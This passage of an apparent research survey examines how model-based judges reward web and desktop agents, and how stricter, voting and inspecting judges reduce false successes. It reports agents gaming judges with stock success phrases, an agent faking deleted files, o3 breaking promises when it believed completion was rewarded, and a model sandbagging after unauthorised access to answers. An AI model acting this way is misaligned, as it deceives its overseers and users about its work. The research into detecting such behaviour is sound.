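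*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) offers a possible reason why some studies find new failures and others find only inherited ones. In its experiments, hacking increased with the "universality" of a flaw, which apparently means how widely the same wrong behaviour earned reward across prompts. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, which suggests that it depends on the model applying what it learned on one task to others. The experiments did not involve web agents, but a habit of falsely claiming completion could carry over between websites in the same way.

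*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme gap in simulated robot training, where a vision-language model gave steadily higher rewards to a robot that never completed its assembly task.

### Learning what the grader wants

Beyond particular tricks, an agent might learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they tested for it in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, measuring how much the models' behaviour depended on their beliefs about the grader.

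To change those beliefs, they trained two copies of each version on invented news articles, textbooks and research papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. If the copies follow the grader, their coding styles will differ, and the size of the difference measures reward-seeking. The preference was not stated in the prompt, though that would have been simpler, because a capable model might recognise it as a test.

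Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more on average than earlier ones. Results changed much less in comparisons between other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU law. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not to instructions in general.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives results for an honesty test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without it.

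| Version of o3 | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any invented documents, so telling it that the grader rewards completion changed little. Telling it that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect.

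A reward-seeking agent could be a particular problem for a lenient judge. An ordinary agent has to find, by chance, a failure that the judge accepts before training can reinforce it, whereas an agent that understands how the judge works could exploit the same weakness on a task it had never tried. But if the judge rewards only real successes, a reward-seeking agent and an honest one behave alike, so good training results don't show which kind the developer has.

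Højmark and colleagues found that training a model to cheat on its tests makes it more reward-seeking. In one open model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The researchers didn't train web agents or vary the leniency of a judge, so their results don't show that lenient judging causes reward-seeking.

Højmark and colleagues also cite the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Claude Mythos once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Neither case shows that a lenient judge taught the model to behave this way.

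### The evidence for each habit

The evidence for particular habits varies, and some of it comes from systems only loosely related to web agents.

| Habit | Kind of evidence | System |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming completion | Examples | A model that simulates environments |
| Inventing results | Examples | An agent that works in a terminal |
| Giving up | Measured, and it became less common | A desktop agent |
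| Stopping early | Predicted, although runs did become shorter | A web agent |
| Taking the first plausible item | Predicted | None |

The clearest example of a false claim of success comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trained a model to predict what an environment would display after an agent's action. A judge scored the predictions, and the model learned to raise its scores by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions did not make the predictions more accurate. A web agent could write the same phrase in its final answer, but this example does not show how often one would.

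*Tmax* (2026) describes an agent trained with reinforcement learning that invented results. It accidentally deleted the financial documents it was supposed to read, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the table of invoices by hand. It reasoned that the evaluation probably checked only the final state. The run scored 0. A light review of the agent's test runs found only one other clear case of reward hacking. The paper does not compare the agent with its version before this training, so the behavior may not have come from its rewards.

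Giving up is the only habit in the table with figures from before and after training with a judge. The ZeroGUI agent, whose judge accepted many failed runs, became worse at recognising impossible tasks. Yang and colleagues' scores for each stage imply that training on generated tasks caused the decline, to about 58% success, and that further training on the benchmark's own tasks partly reversed it. Yao and colleagues found the opposite in image questions, where a reward that favoured refusals taught models to refuse harmless requests. Whether models learn to give up too rarely or too often seems to depend on which kind of failure earns reward.

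The shorter runs in OpenWebRL are the closest evidence on agents stopping early, but they don't show that the agent left more tasks unfinished. Zhang and colleagues identify a more specific risk in their own phone system. Its judge checks for success after every action and can reward a question-answering run before the agent has given the answer. An agent trained this way could learn to stop after finding the answer, without giving it.

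If a judge overlooks one condition among several, one would expect an agent trained with it to learn to take the first plausible item. Yang and colleagues attributed 27 of the 100 failed runs they read to weak reasoning or missing knowledge, including runs in which the agent met most conditions of a search but overlooked one. They didn't measure whether such failures had become more common. In two long shopping runs that they published, the agent did reject products that matched only part of the request, but they chose these runs to illustrate the agent's abilities.

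### When similar judges reward and score an agent

In many of these results, one model rewarded the agent during training and another scored it in testing. If the two models make the same mistakes, an agent that has learned to exploit those mistakes also gets a higher test score. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent and its evaluator can reinforce shared blind spots as they adapt to each other.

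The OpenWebRL curves are a clear case of this circularity. GPT-4.1 scored all three agents, but it had also supplied one agent's rewards and was used to train the judge that rewarded another. Only the agent rewarded by Qwen3-VL-8B was scored by a model that had no role in its rewards. Some of that agent's disadvantage could therefore reflect differences between the judges' standards, although those differences alone are unlikely to explain a substantial gap.

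The official benchmark scores in the first table are less circular, because GPT-4o scored WebVoyager and DeepShop, and o4-mini scored Online-Mind2Web. But both judges come from OpenAI, as does GPT-4.1. Choosing a judge from another developer may not fully solve the problem, since Sun and colleagues found that the main error across a wide range of judges was accepting incomplete tasks as successes.

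OpenWebRL's average score rose from 52.0% to 68.4% when GPT-4.1 supplied the rewards. Suppose the judge behind these scores initially accepted 90% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones. If those rates stayed fixed, real success would have risen from about 46% to 69%, more than the scores suggest. But if the agent had learned to fail more convincingly, and the judge came to accept 50% of failed runs, almost the same scores could occur with no improvement in real success. The second case is extreme, and the truth is probably much closer to the first, and human labels on accepted runs would show how close.

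The test of OpenWebRL's distilled judge has the same weakness. The judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new runs, but a judge trained to copy GPT-4.1 will also copy some of its errors. On AgentRewardBench, which experts labeled, the judge's precision was 72.8%. Yang and colleagues consider this a lower bound because the benchmark's agents use different actions and provide less feedback.

*LiteGUI* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL-32B to score the agent's plans during training and GPT-5.4 to decide whether the finished agent completes its tasks. The training judge had a recall of 94.5% but a precision of 81.2%, which the paper interprets as a possible optimistic bias. The paper also cautions that the judge's agreement with people on a fixed set of examples doesn't rule out reward hacking, because the agent can learn to produce examples unlike those in the set.

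## Stricter judging from the recorded run alone

Developers can make a judge stricter without returning to the website by changing how it reads the record of a run. A stricter judge is an improvement only if it still accepts most of the successful runs, since a judge could avoid accepting failed runs by rejecting everything. Youden's index, J, measures this trade-off as the share of successful runs that the judge accepts minus the share of failed runs that it accepts.

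### How the Universal Verifier reads a run

Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, and calls a model many times for each run. In the first call, the model is given only the task and writes the rubric. In an early version, the model wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single call, and it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. If the run showed the 1.5-litre kettle, for example, the rubric might have required a blue kettle under $40 and left out the capacity. A second call checks whether any criteria depend on each other, so that the agent doesn't lose points twice for one mistake.

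A third call scores the rubric from the agent's text, without screenshots. In the kettle run with the misread price, the agent wrote $34.99, so the price criterion would probably get full marks. A later call scores the same criterion with screenshots, which show $43.99, and the drop in score exposes the false claim. Rosset and colleagues score twice because a model that is given the screenshots from the start may use them to justify claims that the agent made without any basis.

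Between the two scorings, the verifier chooses which screenshots to use. A model rates each screenshot from 0 to 10 for its relevance to each criterion. In the face-wash task described earlier, one screenshot from the middle of the run scored 10 for identifying the recommended product and 0 for progress towards buying it, and the last screenshot's scores were the reverse. The verifier keeps the few highest-scoring screenshots for each criterion. It breaks ties in favour of the later screenshot, which is more likely to show the current state of the page. The judge can therefore see the kettle's product page even if the agent left it thirty steps before the end.

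Further calls extract the relevant evidence from these screenshots, decide which conditional criteria apply, and compare the rubric's assumptions with what the site showed. The model then scores the whole rubric again, and the screenshots override the agent's account. In the face-wash run, the agent lost a point at this stage for miscopying the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".

A separate call looks for unrequested side effects, such as an added warranty, because a rubric written in advance can't list everything an agent might do wrong. The last call gives a yes-or-no verdict on the outcome, separate from the process score. Developers can repeat the final steps several times and take the median rubric score and the majority verdict.

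For a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier made 65 model calls: three to write, check and first score the rubric, 47 to rate the screenshots, ten to extract evidence, and five for the remaining steps. Many of these calls can run at the same time, and a smaller model can rate the screenshots. A run with ten screenshots would need at most 28 calls. At 28 calls each, the 43,200 verdicts in a typical OpenWebRL training run could require about 1.2 million calls, compared with 43,200 for a simple judge that makes one call per verdict.

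### How much comes from the model

The verifier uses a newer model than the older judges originally did. Giving the WebVoyager judge the same model, GPT-5.2, made it accept far fewer failed runs but reject many more successful ones. It still made both kinds of error more often than the verifier, so Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier's advantage comes from its design and not its model.

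Their other tests suggest that both matter. They also ran the entire verifier with older models on the same runs:

| Judge | Model | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.52 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 15% | 25% | 0.60 |
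| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.46 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.67 |

With each model, the verifier made fewer errors of both kinds than the older judge, so its design does more than make the model stricter. But with GPT-4o it still accepted more than a third of the failed runs. Better rubrics barely helped. When GPT-5.2 wrote them and GPT-4o did the scoring, the verifier accepted 34% of failed runs. The near-zero false acceptance rate therefore depends on both the design and a strong model to read the evidence.

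The 1% figure is also imprecise. The published percentages fit about 59 failed runs, so a single mistake changes the rate by 1.7 points. Even a judge that accepted none of 59 failed runs could have a true false acceptance rate as high as 5%. For an agent that succeeds in 20% of its runs, a 1% rate would give a precision of 94%, but a 5% rate would give only 77%.

The verifier's lead was smaller on the Online-Mind2Web runs, which its designer had not used for tuning. J was 0.61 for the verifier and 0.54 for the WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2. This comparison probably favours the verifier, because the annotators had seen its verdicts before giving their final labels.

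### Structure and longer instructions

Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the verifier's improvement during development to better rubrics. The AI research agent later refined the expert's best version. Its most effective change was to pass the rubric score to the final step, with a rule that a run scoring at least 95% can fail only if the model identifies a specific critical problem.

By then the prompts were so long that the model sometimes ignored rules in them. The research agent partly fixed this by adding a required field where the model checked the named rules before giving its verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a similar result for a judge of code quality. Improvement from rewriting the judge's rubric levelled off over six rounds, and the only reliable gain came from constraining the order of its output. That test is weak evidence about web judges,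 and a model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 code projects.

### Fewer false successes, more false rejections

Dividing a task into criteria doesn't always make a judge better at telling success from failure. In *VeriCUA*, Sun and colleagues compared four judges on OSReward's hard set, all using Gemini 3 Flash. One reads the recording in a single pass. CUAJudge lists key points from the task and checks them against a sample of screenshots. OS-Themis checks a series of milestones and then reviews its findings. *VeriCUA* searches the recording for evidence on each requirement.

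The published accuracy and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on successful and failed runs, imply these error rates:

| Judge | Accuracy | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 57.4% | 54% | 16% | 0.30 |
| CUAJudge | 63.4% | 35% | 40% | 0.25 |
| OS-Themis | 65.7% | 30% | 43% | 0.26 |
| *VeriCUA* | 70.4% | 26% | 37% | 0.37 |

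CUAJudge and OS-Themis accept fewer failed runs than the single-pass judge, but they reject so many more successful ones that their J is slightly lower. Their accuracy is higher only because 70% of the hard set consists of failures. *VeriCUA* also rejects more successful runs, but its reduction in accepted failures outweighs this.

One reason may be that *VeriCUA* requires evidence for both kinds of verdict. It checks the recording in up to three separate passes, forwards for support and backwards for signs of failure. A requirement counts as met only if every completed pass finds direct evidence for it, and as unmet only if separate checks contradict it. With a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, VeriCUA's accuracy on the hard set rose by another 2.7 points, while CUAJudge's fell by 0.7 and OS-Themis's rose by 0.4.

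If a judge gives a numerical score, a developer can control how strict it is by setting the passing score. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) describe in *E-valuator* how to set this threshold from a small labelled sample. Their method limits how often the judge rejects successful runs, and they note that the same technique can instead limit how often it misses failures.

Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that the judge accepts no more than 5% of failed runs. The sample must contain at least n failed runs, where

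0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest such n is 59. With exactly 59, the judge can accept only runs that score higher than every failed run in the sample. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. The guarantee applies only to runs like those in the sample, so the developer may need new labels as training changes the agent. It also doesn't limit how many successful runs the judge rejects. If failed runs often score as high as successful ones, the judge may accept almost no runs at a safe threshold.

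### More reasoning, more screenshots, more attempts

Letting a judge think for longer helps weak models more than strong ones, as described earlier. Sun and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.5 in OSReward. Its accuracy rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 89.5% at high effort and 90.4% at the highest setting. The extra reasoning brought one of the best judges up to the 90% that many developers want, but didn't remove most of its errors.

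More screenshots made no consistent difference on OSReward as a whole. But the later *VeriCUA* experiments found that on the hard set, a simple judge became more accurate when it received more of the final screenshots, though it still did worse than *VeriCUA*. Extra images seem to help mainly when the usual five leave out something important, which they don't in most runs in the full set.

Asking the same judge repeatedly also improves accuracy only slightly. Having the single-pass judge read each run ten times raised its accuracy from 82.2% to 83.5% on the full set and from 57.4% to 58.5% on the hard set. Majority voting among OSReward's strongest judges helped little because these judges tend to fail on the same runs, and voting corrects a mistake only when most of them get that run right.

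### Requiring every judge to agree

A unanimous vote does more to reduce false successes than a majority vote. *CUARewardBench* tests a version that counts a run as successful only if all the judges accept it and as failed only if all reject it. Other runs get no verdict. The three judges were Qwen2.5-VL-32B with a strict prompt and GLM-4.5V with two prompts, one strict and one more lenient.

The published percentages correspond to these counts:

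| Rule | Successful runs accepted, of 139 | Failed runs accepted, of 133 | Runs without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V alone, strict prompt | 107 | 22 | 0 |
| Majority of three judges | 120 | 27 | 0 |
| All three judges agree | 79 | 9 | 94 |

The majority vote accepted more failures than the best single judge did. Requiring a unanimous vote reduced the number of accepted failures to nine, but it also accepted 41 fewer successes than the majority vote. It left 54 successful runs without a verdict and wrongly rejected another six.

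The judges' mistakes overlapped here too. Qwen2.5-VL-32B accepted 24 failed runs, and GLM-4.5V with the strict prompt accepted 22. Nine of these runs were the same, compared with about four if the judges' errors had been unrelated. Adding the third judge removed none of the nine. It mainly made the rejections more reliable, because many successful runs that the other two had both rejected were now left without a verdict.

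A second model still helped more than a second reading by the same model. Requiring two readings by GLM-4.5V to agree reduced accepted failures from 22 to 17, while requiring GLM-4.5V and Qwen2.5-VL-32B to agree reduced them to nine. *CODA* (2025), which trains a computer-use agent, also found that combining models improved precision. Its judge took a vote across four readings by a 72-billion-parameter model. Adding screenshots at several resolutions and then a second model raised precision from 76.1% to 81.2% on one set of runs and from 58.6% to 69.5% on another. Recall fell by less than three points on both sets.

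These results don't necessarily conflict with OSReward, where voting added little. The judges in *CUARewardBench* and *CODA* were older and weaker, so they made more mistakes that another judge could correct. OSReward also measured the accuracy of a majority vote, and accuracy can stay almost the same when a stricter rule reduces false successes but adds false rejections.

Developers must also decide how to handle runs that receive no verdict. If they give these runs a reward of 0, training treats the 54 undecided successes as failures and can make the agent less likely to repeat them. Leaving the runs out avoids this but gives the agent fewer examples to learn from. The missing successes may also be the unusual ones, such as a run that reached the goal by an unexpected route. *CUARewardBench* raises this possibility but does not test its voting method in reinforcement learning.

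Unanimity is also less reliable for weak agents. If the agent succeeded in only 10% of its runs and the judges' error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 48% for a unanimous vote and about 32% for a majority vote.

### OS-Shepherd

Sun and colleagues used agreement between judges to train a cheaper one. They had several strong models judge a large collection of runs, kept those on which the verdicts were nearly unanimous, and trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate the models' reasoning and verdicts on about 97,000 examples. They then used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes that the new judge got wrong by default but sometimes judged correctly when asked again. On OSReward, the original Qwen3.5-9B accepts 40% of the failed runs and rejects 1% of the successful ones. The trained judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, accepts 14% of the failed runs and rejects 13% of the successful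 ones, with an accuracy of 86.1%. The imitation stage produced most of the gain in accuracy, while reinforcement learning mainly reduced false successes and increased false rejections. Sun and colleagues estimate that 51,200 verdicts, enough for a modest training run, would cost about $68, compared with $4,000 for Claude Opus 4.8. Selecting labels by agreement can't remove mistakes that all the strong models share, and OS-Shepherd-9B still accepts 42% of failures on the hard set.

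### What the recording never showed

All these methods work only if the run displayed the evidence. In the GIMP task described earlier, the agent had to compress an image to less than 600 kilobytes, but no screenshot showed the file's size. Suppose one agent saves a file of 580 kilobytes and another saves one of 620, and their screenshots, actions and final messages are identical. A strict judge would reject both runs, and a lenient one would accept both.

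Web tasks can fail in the same way. A shop may show a confirmation page for the kettle and then cancel the order because the payment failed. A travel site may accept a new phone number on the screen but not save it to the user's account.

A strict judge can encourage agents to reveal more of this evidence. If it rewards the GIMP task only when the file size appears on the screen, the agent has a reason to open the file's properties before finishing. But many existing recordings contain no such check, and an agent may not know which hidden result matters. When a successful run and a failed run leave identical records, a judge can't tell them apart, even with a better rubric, voting or a stronger model.

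## Judges that inspect the site or app themselves

A re-checking judge takes over the browser, phone or computer after the agent stops, and operates or queries it to look for decisive evidence that the recording lacks. For the kettle task, it could check the shop's order history for the order. For the GIMP task, it could read the size of the saved file.

Looking something up is usually easier than doing the task. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on the AndroidWorld benchmark with V-Droid, a phone agent. V-Droid completed 53.6% of the tasks, in an average of 14.7 steps, and 66.7% of the matching look-ups, in an average of 6.2 steps. But because it failed a third of the look-ups, a judge that relies on such an agent will often fail to find the evidence.

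### Planning the look-up separately

In ProRe, a general model reads the task and plans a look-up. If the task is to take two photos, the look-up might be for the newest photos in the gallery. A phone agent then carries out the look-up and summarises both the original run and its own findings as short claims. The general model compares the two sets of claims and decides whether the original run succeeded.

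On more than 3,000 phone runs, ProRe averaged 93.7% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the best of four judges that read only the recording. In a small trial on 46 browser tasks, it scored 93.5% against 87.0%, a difference of three tasks.

Dai and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time. Their percentages fit a set of 116 runs and imply these error rates:

| Version of the judge | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
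|---|---|---|
| Reads the recording only | 16% | 7% |
| Adds look-ups from a simple prompt | 6% | 15% |
| Has the general model plan the look-ups | 4% | 13% |
| Compares claims | 7% | 7% |
| Repeats the look-up if needed | 5% | 5% |

Simple look-ups made the judge stricter, but they also doubled its false rejections, probably because a failed look-up resembles a failed task. The later steps reversed most of that increase. Each change affected only a few runs, so the exact ranking of the versions is uncertain.

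### Listing conditions, then checking files and settings

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, describe a judge for Ubuntu desktops that works in three steps:

1. It reads the task and the first and last screenshots, and lists the conditions that must hold if the agent succeeded.
2. It checks each condition with a tool, reads the result and decides whether to look further. It can run commands, read files, inspect documents and spreadsheets, or use the mouse and keyboard, which its instructions treat as a last resort.
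3. It marks a condition as met only if it finds explicit evidence. The reward is the share of conditions met, and a reward above 0.8 counts as success.

Under this threshold, a run that misses one of five conditions scores exactly 0.8 and fails, but a run that misses one of six scores 0.83 and passes.

In one task, the user wanted the video player VLC to hide its controls permanently. The last screenshot showed no controls but couldn't show whether the setting would survive a restart. The inspecting judge found the saved setting in VLC's configuration file and accepted the run. In another task, the agent had updated a spreadsheet with a command, but the open window still displayed the old values. A judge that saw only the screenshots rejected the run, but the inspecting judge accepted it after reading the file.

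Shi and colleagues tested the system on 321 desktop runs. A judge could typically assess only 40 of them from the screen. The table compares the system with judges from two earlier ones, ZeroGUI and DistRL.

| Judge | Accuracy | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI, screenshots only | 67.6% | 19% | 44% |
| DistRL, screenshots only | 78.8% | 6% | 35% |
| Interactive Reward Agent with Qwen3.6 | 85.0% | 10% | 20% |
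| Interactive Reward Agent with GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 5% | 22% |

Inspection mainly reduced false rejections compared with DistRL, the best screenshot judge. DistRL already rejected most runs whose result wasn't visible in the screenshots, so there were few false successes for inspection to remove. In a separate test on 100 runs with human labels, the inspection system with GPT-5.5 accepted none of the 71 failures and rejected 6 of the 29 successes.

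### Reading the record before touching the machine

A judge does not need to inspect the site or app if the recording already shows whether the agent succeeded. VAGEN, the system in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), therefore starts with the evidence that takes the least work to check. A model first summarises what the agent saw and did at each step, leaving out the agent's plans and interpretations. The judge reads this summary with the final screenshot and gives a verdict if the evidence is clear. If not, it opens earlier screenshots of its choice. It runs commands or operates the machine only if these are also inconclusive.

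One task was to turn on Do Not Disturb in Ubuntu. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed. The agent claimed success, although no screenshot showed whether the switch had moved. The judge checked the screenshots from before and after the click, then noticed a notification still on the desktop, which was suspicious. It opened the wrong menu first, then found the right one and saw that the switch was off. After confirming this with several commands, it marked the run as a failure.

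Cui and colleagues compared judges on 361 desktop tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model in every judge. They had two agents attempt the tasks, one built on the same Claude model and the other on the weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Human reviewers corrected the benchmark's programmatic checks, which had rejected 34 of the Claude agent's successes. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply these error rates:

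| Judge | Failed runs accepted, Claude agent | Successful runs rejected, Claude agent | Failed runs accepted, UI-TARS agent | Successful runs rejected, UI-TARS agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI, screenshots only | 25% | 12% | 10% | 21% |
| ProRe | 19% | 9% | 9% | 18% |
| VAGEN | 11% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Here inspection reduced both kinds of error. But every judge, including those that inspected, accepted at least twice as large a share of the stronger agent's failures as of the weaker agent's. This agrees with the earlier evidence that capable agents fail more convincingly.

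VAGEN's accuracy depended more on operating the screen than on running commands. Measured against the uncorrected checks, its accuracy on the Claude agent's runs fell from 83.1% to 79.4% without mouse and keyboard control, and to 82.0% without commands and code. But commands made up 83% of the Interactive Reward Agent's tool calls with GPT-5.5. The two kinds of tool can often find the same evidence, so frequent use of one doesn't show that the judge needs it.

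### Training a judge to choose its checks

Two systems from 2026 are called VeriCUA. Sun and colleagues' version, described earlier, separates proof from claims. The version by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) is trained with reinforcement learning to decide what to check and when to stop.

The system pairs a small judge model with a separate model that can inspect the machine. The judge reads the agent's actions and latest screenshots, writes three to five checks, and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If any unresolved check could still decide the verdict, the second model inspects the machine for up to 15 steps and returns what it found. The judge can request two such inspections. Training changes only the judge.

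The judge first imitates about 1,270 examples from Kimi K2.6, a larger model, whose verdicts matched the programmatic checks. It then learns from these rewards:

| Verdict | Without inspection | After inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| No verdict | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These numbers determine how confident the judge should be before it skips an inspection. If it always reaches a verdict, and is right with probability q without inspecting and r after inspecting, its average reward is 1.7q − 0.7 without an inspection and r − 0.3 with one. When r is 90%, skipping the inspection earns a higher average reward once q exceeds about 76%. The rewards also penalise false successes and false rejections equally, so a developer who worries more about false successes would need different rewards.

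Wang, Lu and colleagues inspect each end state once and compare the reward with the average over other runs in the batch. They can't use standard GRPO, which would compare several inspections of the same end state, because an inspection can change the state and repeating the agent's actions may not recreate it.

The trained judge requests more specific evidence. When a task required notes on every slide of a presentation, GPT-5.4 requested a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. The trained judge requested a slide without notes, and one such slide was enough to prove failure. To check a hidden setting in the presentation software, it named the menu to open, and the inspection took two steps. A request that named only the setting took nine steps and produced no answer.

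The table shows how often the judge's verdicts matched the programmatic checks on 414 desktop runs, 100 phone runs and 100 web runs. The judge had trained only on desktop tasks.

| Judge | Desktop | Phone | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI, screenshots only, 4 billion parameters | 71.5% | 73.0% | 51.0% |
| VeriCUA before training, 4 billion parameters | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| VeriCUA design with GPT-5.4, untrained | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
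| VeriCUA after training, 4 billion parameters | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% |

After training, a small model judged desktop runs as well as GPT-5.4 did. On websites, training improved the model's agreement with the check by only about one point, and it still disagreed on more than a third of runs. With 100 web runs, small differences between judges could be due to chance.

### Effects on trained agents

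Cui and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that inspection can improve training. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 6,000 generated desktop tasks with rewards from different judges, then tested it on OSWorld-Verified. The model's success rate was 22.4% before training, 30.5% after training with ProRe and 34.3% after training with VAGEN. Every judge that read only recordings produced a weaker agent than ProRe did.

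Shi and colleagues instead compared inspection with handwritten programmatic checks. Agents trained on the same tasks reached 34.0% with the Interactive Reward Agent and 34.9% with the checks. An agent trained on generated tasks, which had no checks, reached 33.5%. These results show that inspection can train agents nearly as well as handwritten checks. They don't show how much the inspection itself contributed, because the comparison didn't include a screenshot judge.

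The gains from the trained VeriCUA were smaller. Wang, Lu and colleagues reported the percentage of 280 desktop tasks that an agent solved at least once in four attempts. The percentages correspond to 123 tasks before the agent was trained, 127 after training with ZeroGUI's judge, 128 with the untrained VeriCUA, and 132 with the trained VeriCUA. Differences of four or five tasks are weak evidence that one judge is better for training than another.

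Inspection also had little direct influence in that experiment, because the trained judge requested it for only about 4% of runs. The judge disagreed with the programmatic checks 18.6% of the time. Wrong rejections and missing verdicts can account for at most 5 of those 18.6 percentage points, so in at least 73% of the disagreements the judge accepted a run that the check rejected. Some of these may be mistakes in the checks, but a judge that can inspect the machine can evidently still be lenient if it rarely does so.

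### Changing the evidence

A judge that inspects the site can destroy evidence of what the agent did, or create misleading evidence. For example, a judge that opens the kettle's checkout page to see what happened might click "Place order" and then find an order that it placed itself, not one the agent placed.

In the VLC task, the judge tried to close and restart the player to see whether the controls stayed hidden. Its three clicks missed, and it read the configuration file instead. In a GIMP task, another judge tried to close the save window that the agent had left open.

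The Interactive Reward Agent's results suggest that changes a judge makes during its inspection can affect a benchmark. Shi and colleagues ran the programmatic checks after each judge had finished. The checks counted 171 successful runs for the screenshot judges, but 152 after inspections with GPT-5.5, 164 with GPT-5.4 and 157 with Qwen3.6. Unstable software and imperfect replays may explain part of the difference. If a judge undid a successful result and then reported failure, the check would also find a failure and the verdict would count as correct. Wang, Lu and colleagues avoid this problem in training by recording the outcome before the inspection begins.

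ProRe tells its general model to ignore any result the inspecting agent caused. Removing this filter lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The filter can correct the judge's account of what happened, but it can't restore a file the inspecting agent deleted.

VAGEN also has a read-only mode that uses instructions and a second model's review to prevent changes to important evidence. Cui and colleagues used this mode to judge the same end state several times and take a majority vote. Accuracy was only slightly lower without the restriction, so harmful changes were probably uncommon in their tests. They still recommend a sandbox with limited permissions.

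### Getting lost and finding nothing

A judge that operates a site needs some of the skills it is testing in the agent. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared static and interactive judges on a related task, choosing the better of two generated web pages. The static judges received the code and, if they accepted images, a screenshot. The interactive judge planned tests, had a UI-TARS agent try them on the working page, and summarised the results.

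Across 654 pairs, the interactive judge matched the human preference 60.6% of the time. The best result for a static judge was 63.9% when judges scored each page separately and 70.3% when they compared the pages side by side. Human evaluators reached 84.6%. Li and colleagues attribute the interactive judge's weakness to mistakes that accumulate between planning and testing. In tests of whether a page supported a particular action, static judges gave too many false positives, while interactive judges missed working features because they couldn't operate them. Newer agents may do better as judges, but a judge that fails to operate a feature can still wrongly attribute that failure to the agent it is evaluating.

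Shi and colleagues found that Qwen3.6 accepted far fewer of the successful runs when it could inspect the desktop only through the mouse and keyboard than when it read only the screenshots. Adding the list of conditions and the other tools reversed the loss. Their judge still treats any condition it can't verify as unmet. This protects against false successes, but it also means the judge rejects successful runs when it looks in the wrong place.

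If the task is to remove something, an empty search can cause a false success. One user wanted Chrome to stop opening a particular website at startup. The judge first searched a folder that didn't exist. If it had taken the empty result as proof that the website was gone, it would have accepted the run without checking anything. But it then found the correct folder, searched the settings and confirmed the result.

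Some errors remain even when the judge finds the right evidence. In the GIMP task with the open save window, the user had asked for a mirrored image. The judge found the flip in the program's history and accepted the run, although the agent hadn't saved the image, because the judge had left saving out of its conditions. In another run, the judge accepted Chrome's standard protection when the programmatic check required the enhanced version. Errors like these can repeat across many runs, so training could teach an agent to leave its edits unsaved even though the judge inspects every result.

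### Why live shops and banks are harder

Most of these results come from virtual computers and phone emulators, where a mistaken click does no harm. Researchers can reset these environments before each run, let a judge read their files, and compare the judge's verdict with a programmatic check.

Even there, recreating an end state is hard. Cui and colleagues note that saving and restoring whole virtual machines is slow, and that repeating an agent's actions can produce a different result. Shi and colleagues dropped 6 of 327 runs because replays ended differently. Wang, Lu and colleagues kept only runs with the same outcome in six replays. These tests therefore leave out some of the instability common on live websites.

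There is less evidence for websites. Wang, Lu and colleagues used self-hosted WebArena sites and told the inspecting model not to leave those sites, buy or send anything, or edit data. None of the five studies reports judge accuracy on signed-in accounts at real shops or banks.

On a live shopping site, a judge can reopen a public product page to check that a kettle holds 1.7 litres, but it must be logged in to read the order history. It could continue in the agent's browser, but the session may expire or the site may demand a one-time code. If the developer gives the judge its own login, that login may also allow purchases. If a bank account has no view-only access, the judge could move money, and its instructions would be the only safeguard.

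A judge can also be wrong because it checks too late or too early. If the kettle's price rises from $38 to $42 after the agent buys it, the product page will make it look as if the agent exceeded the budget. The order record is better evidence because it keeps the price paid. But a judge that checks the order immediately may miss a payment that fails an hour later.

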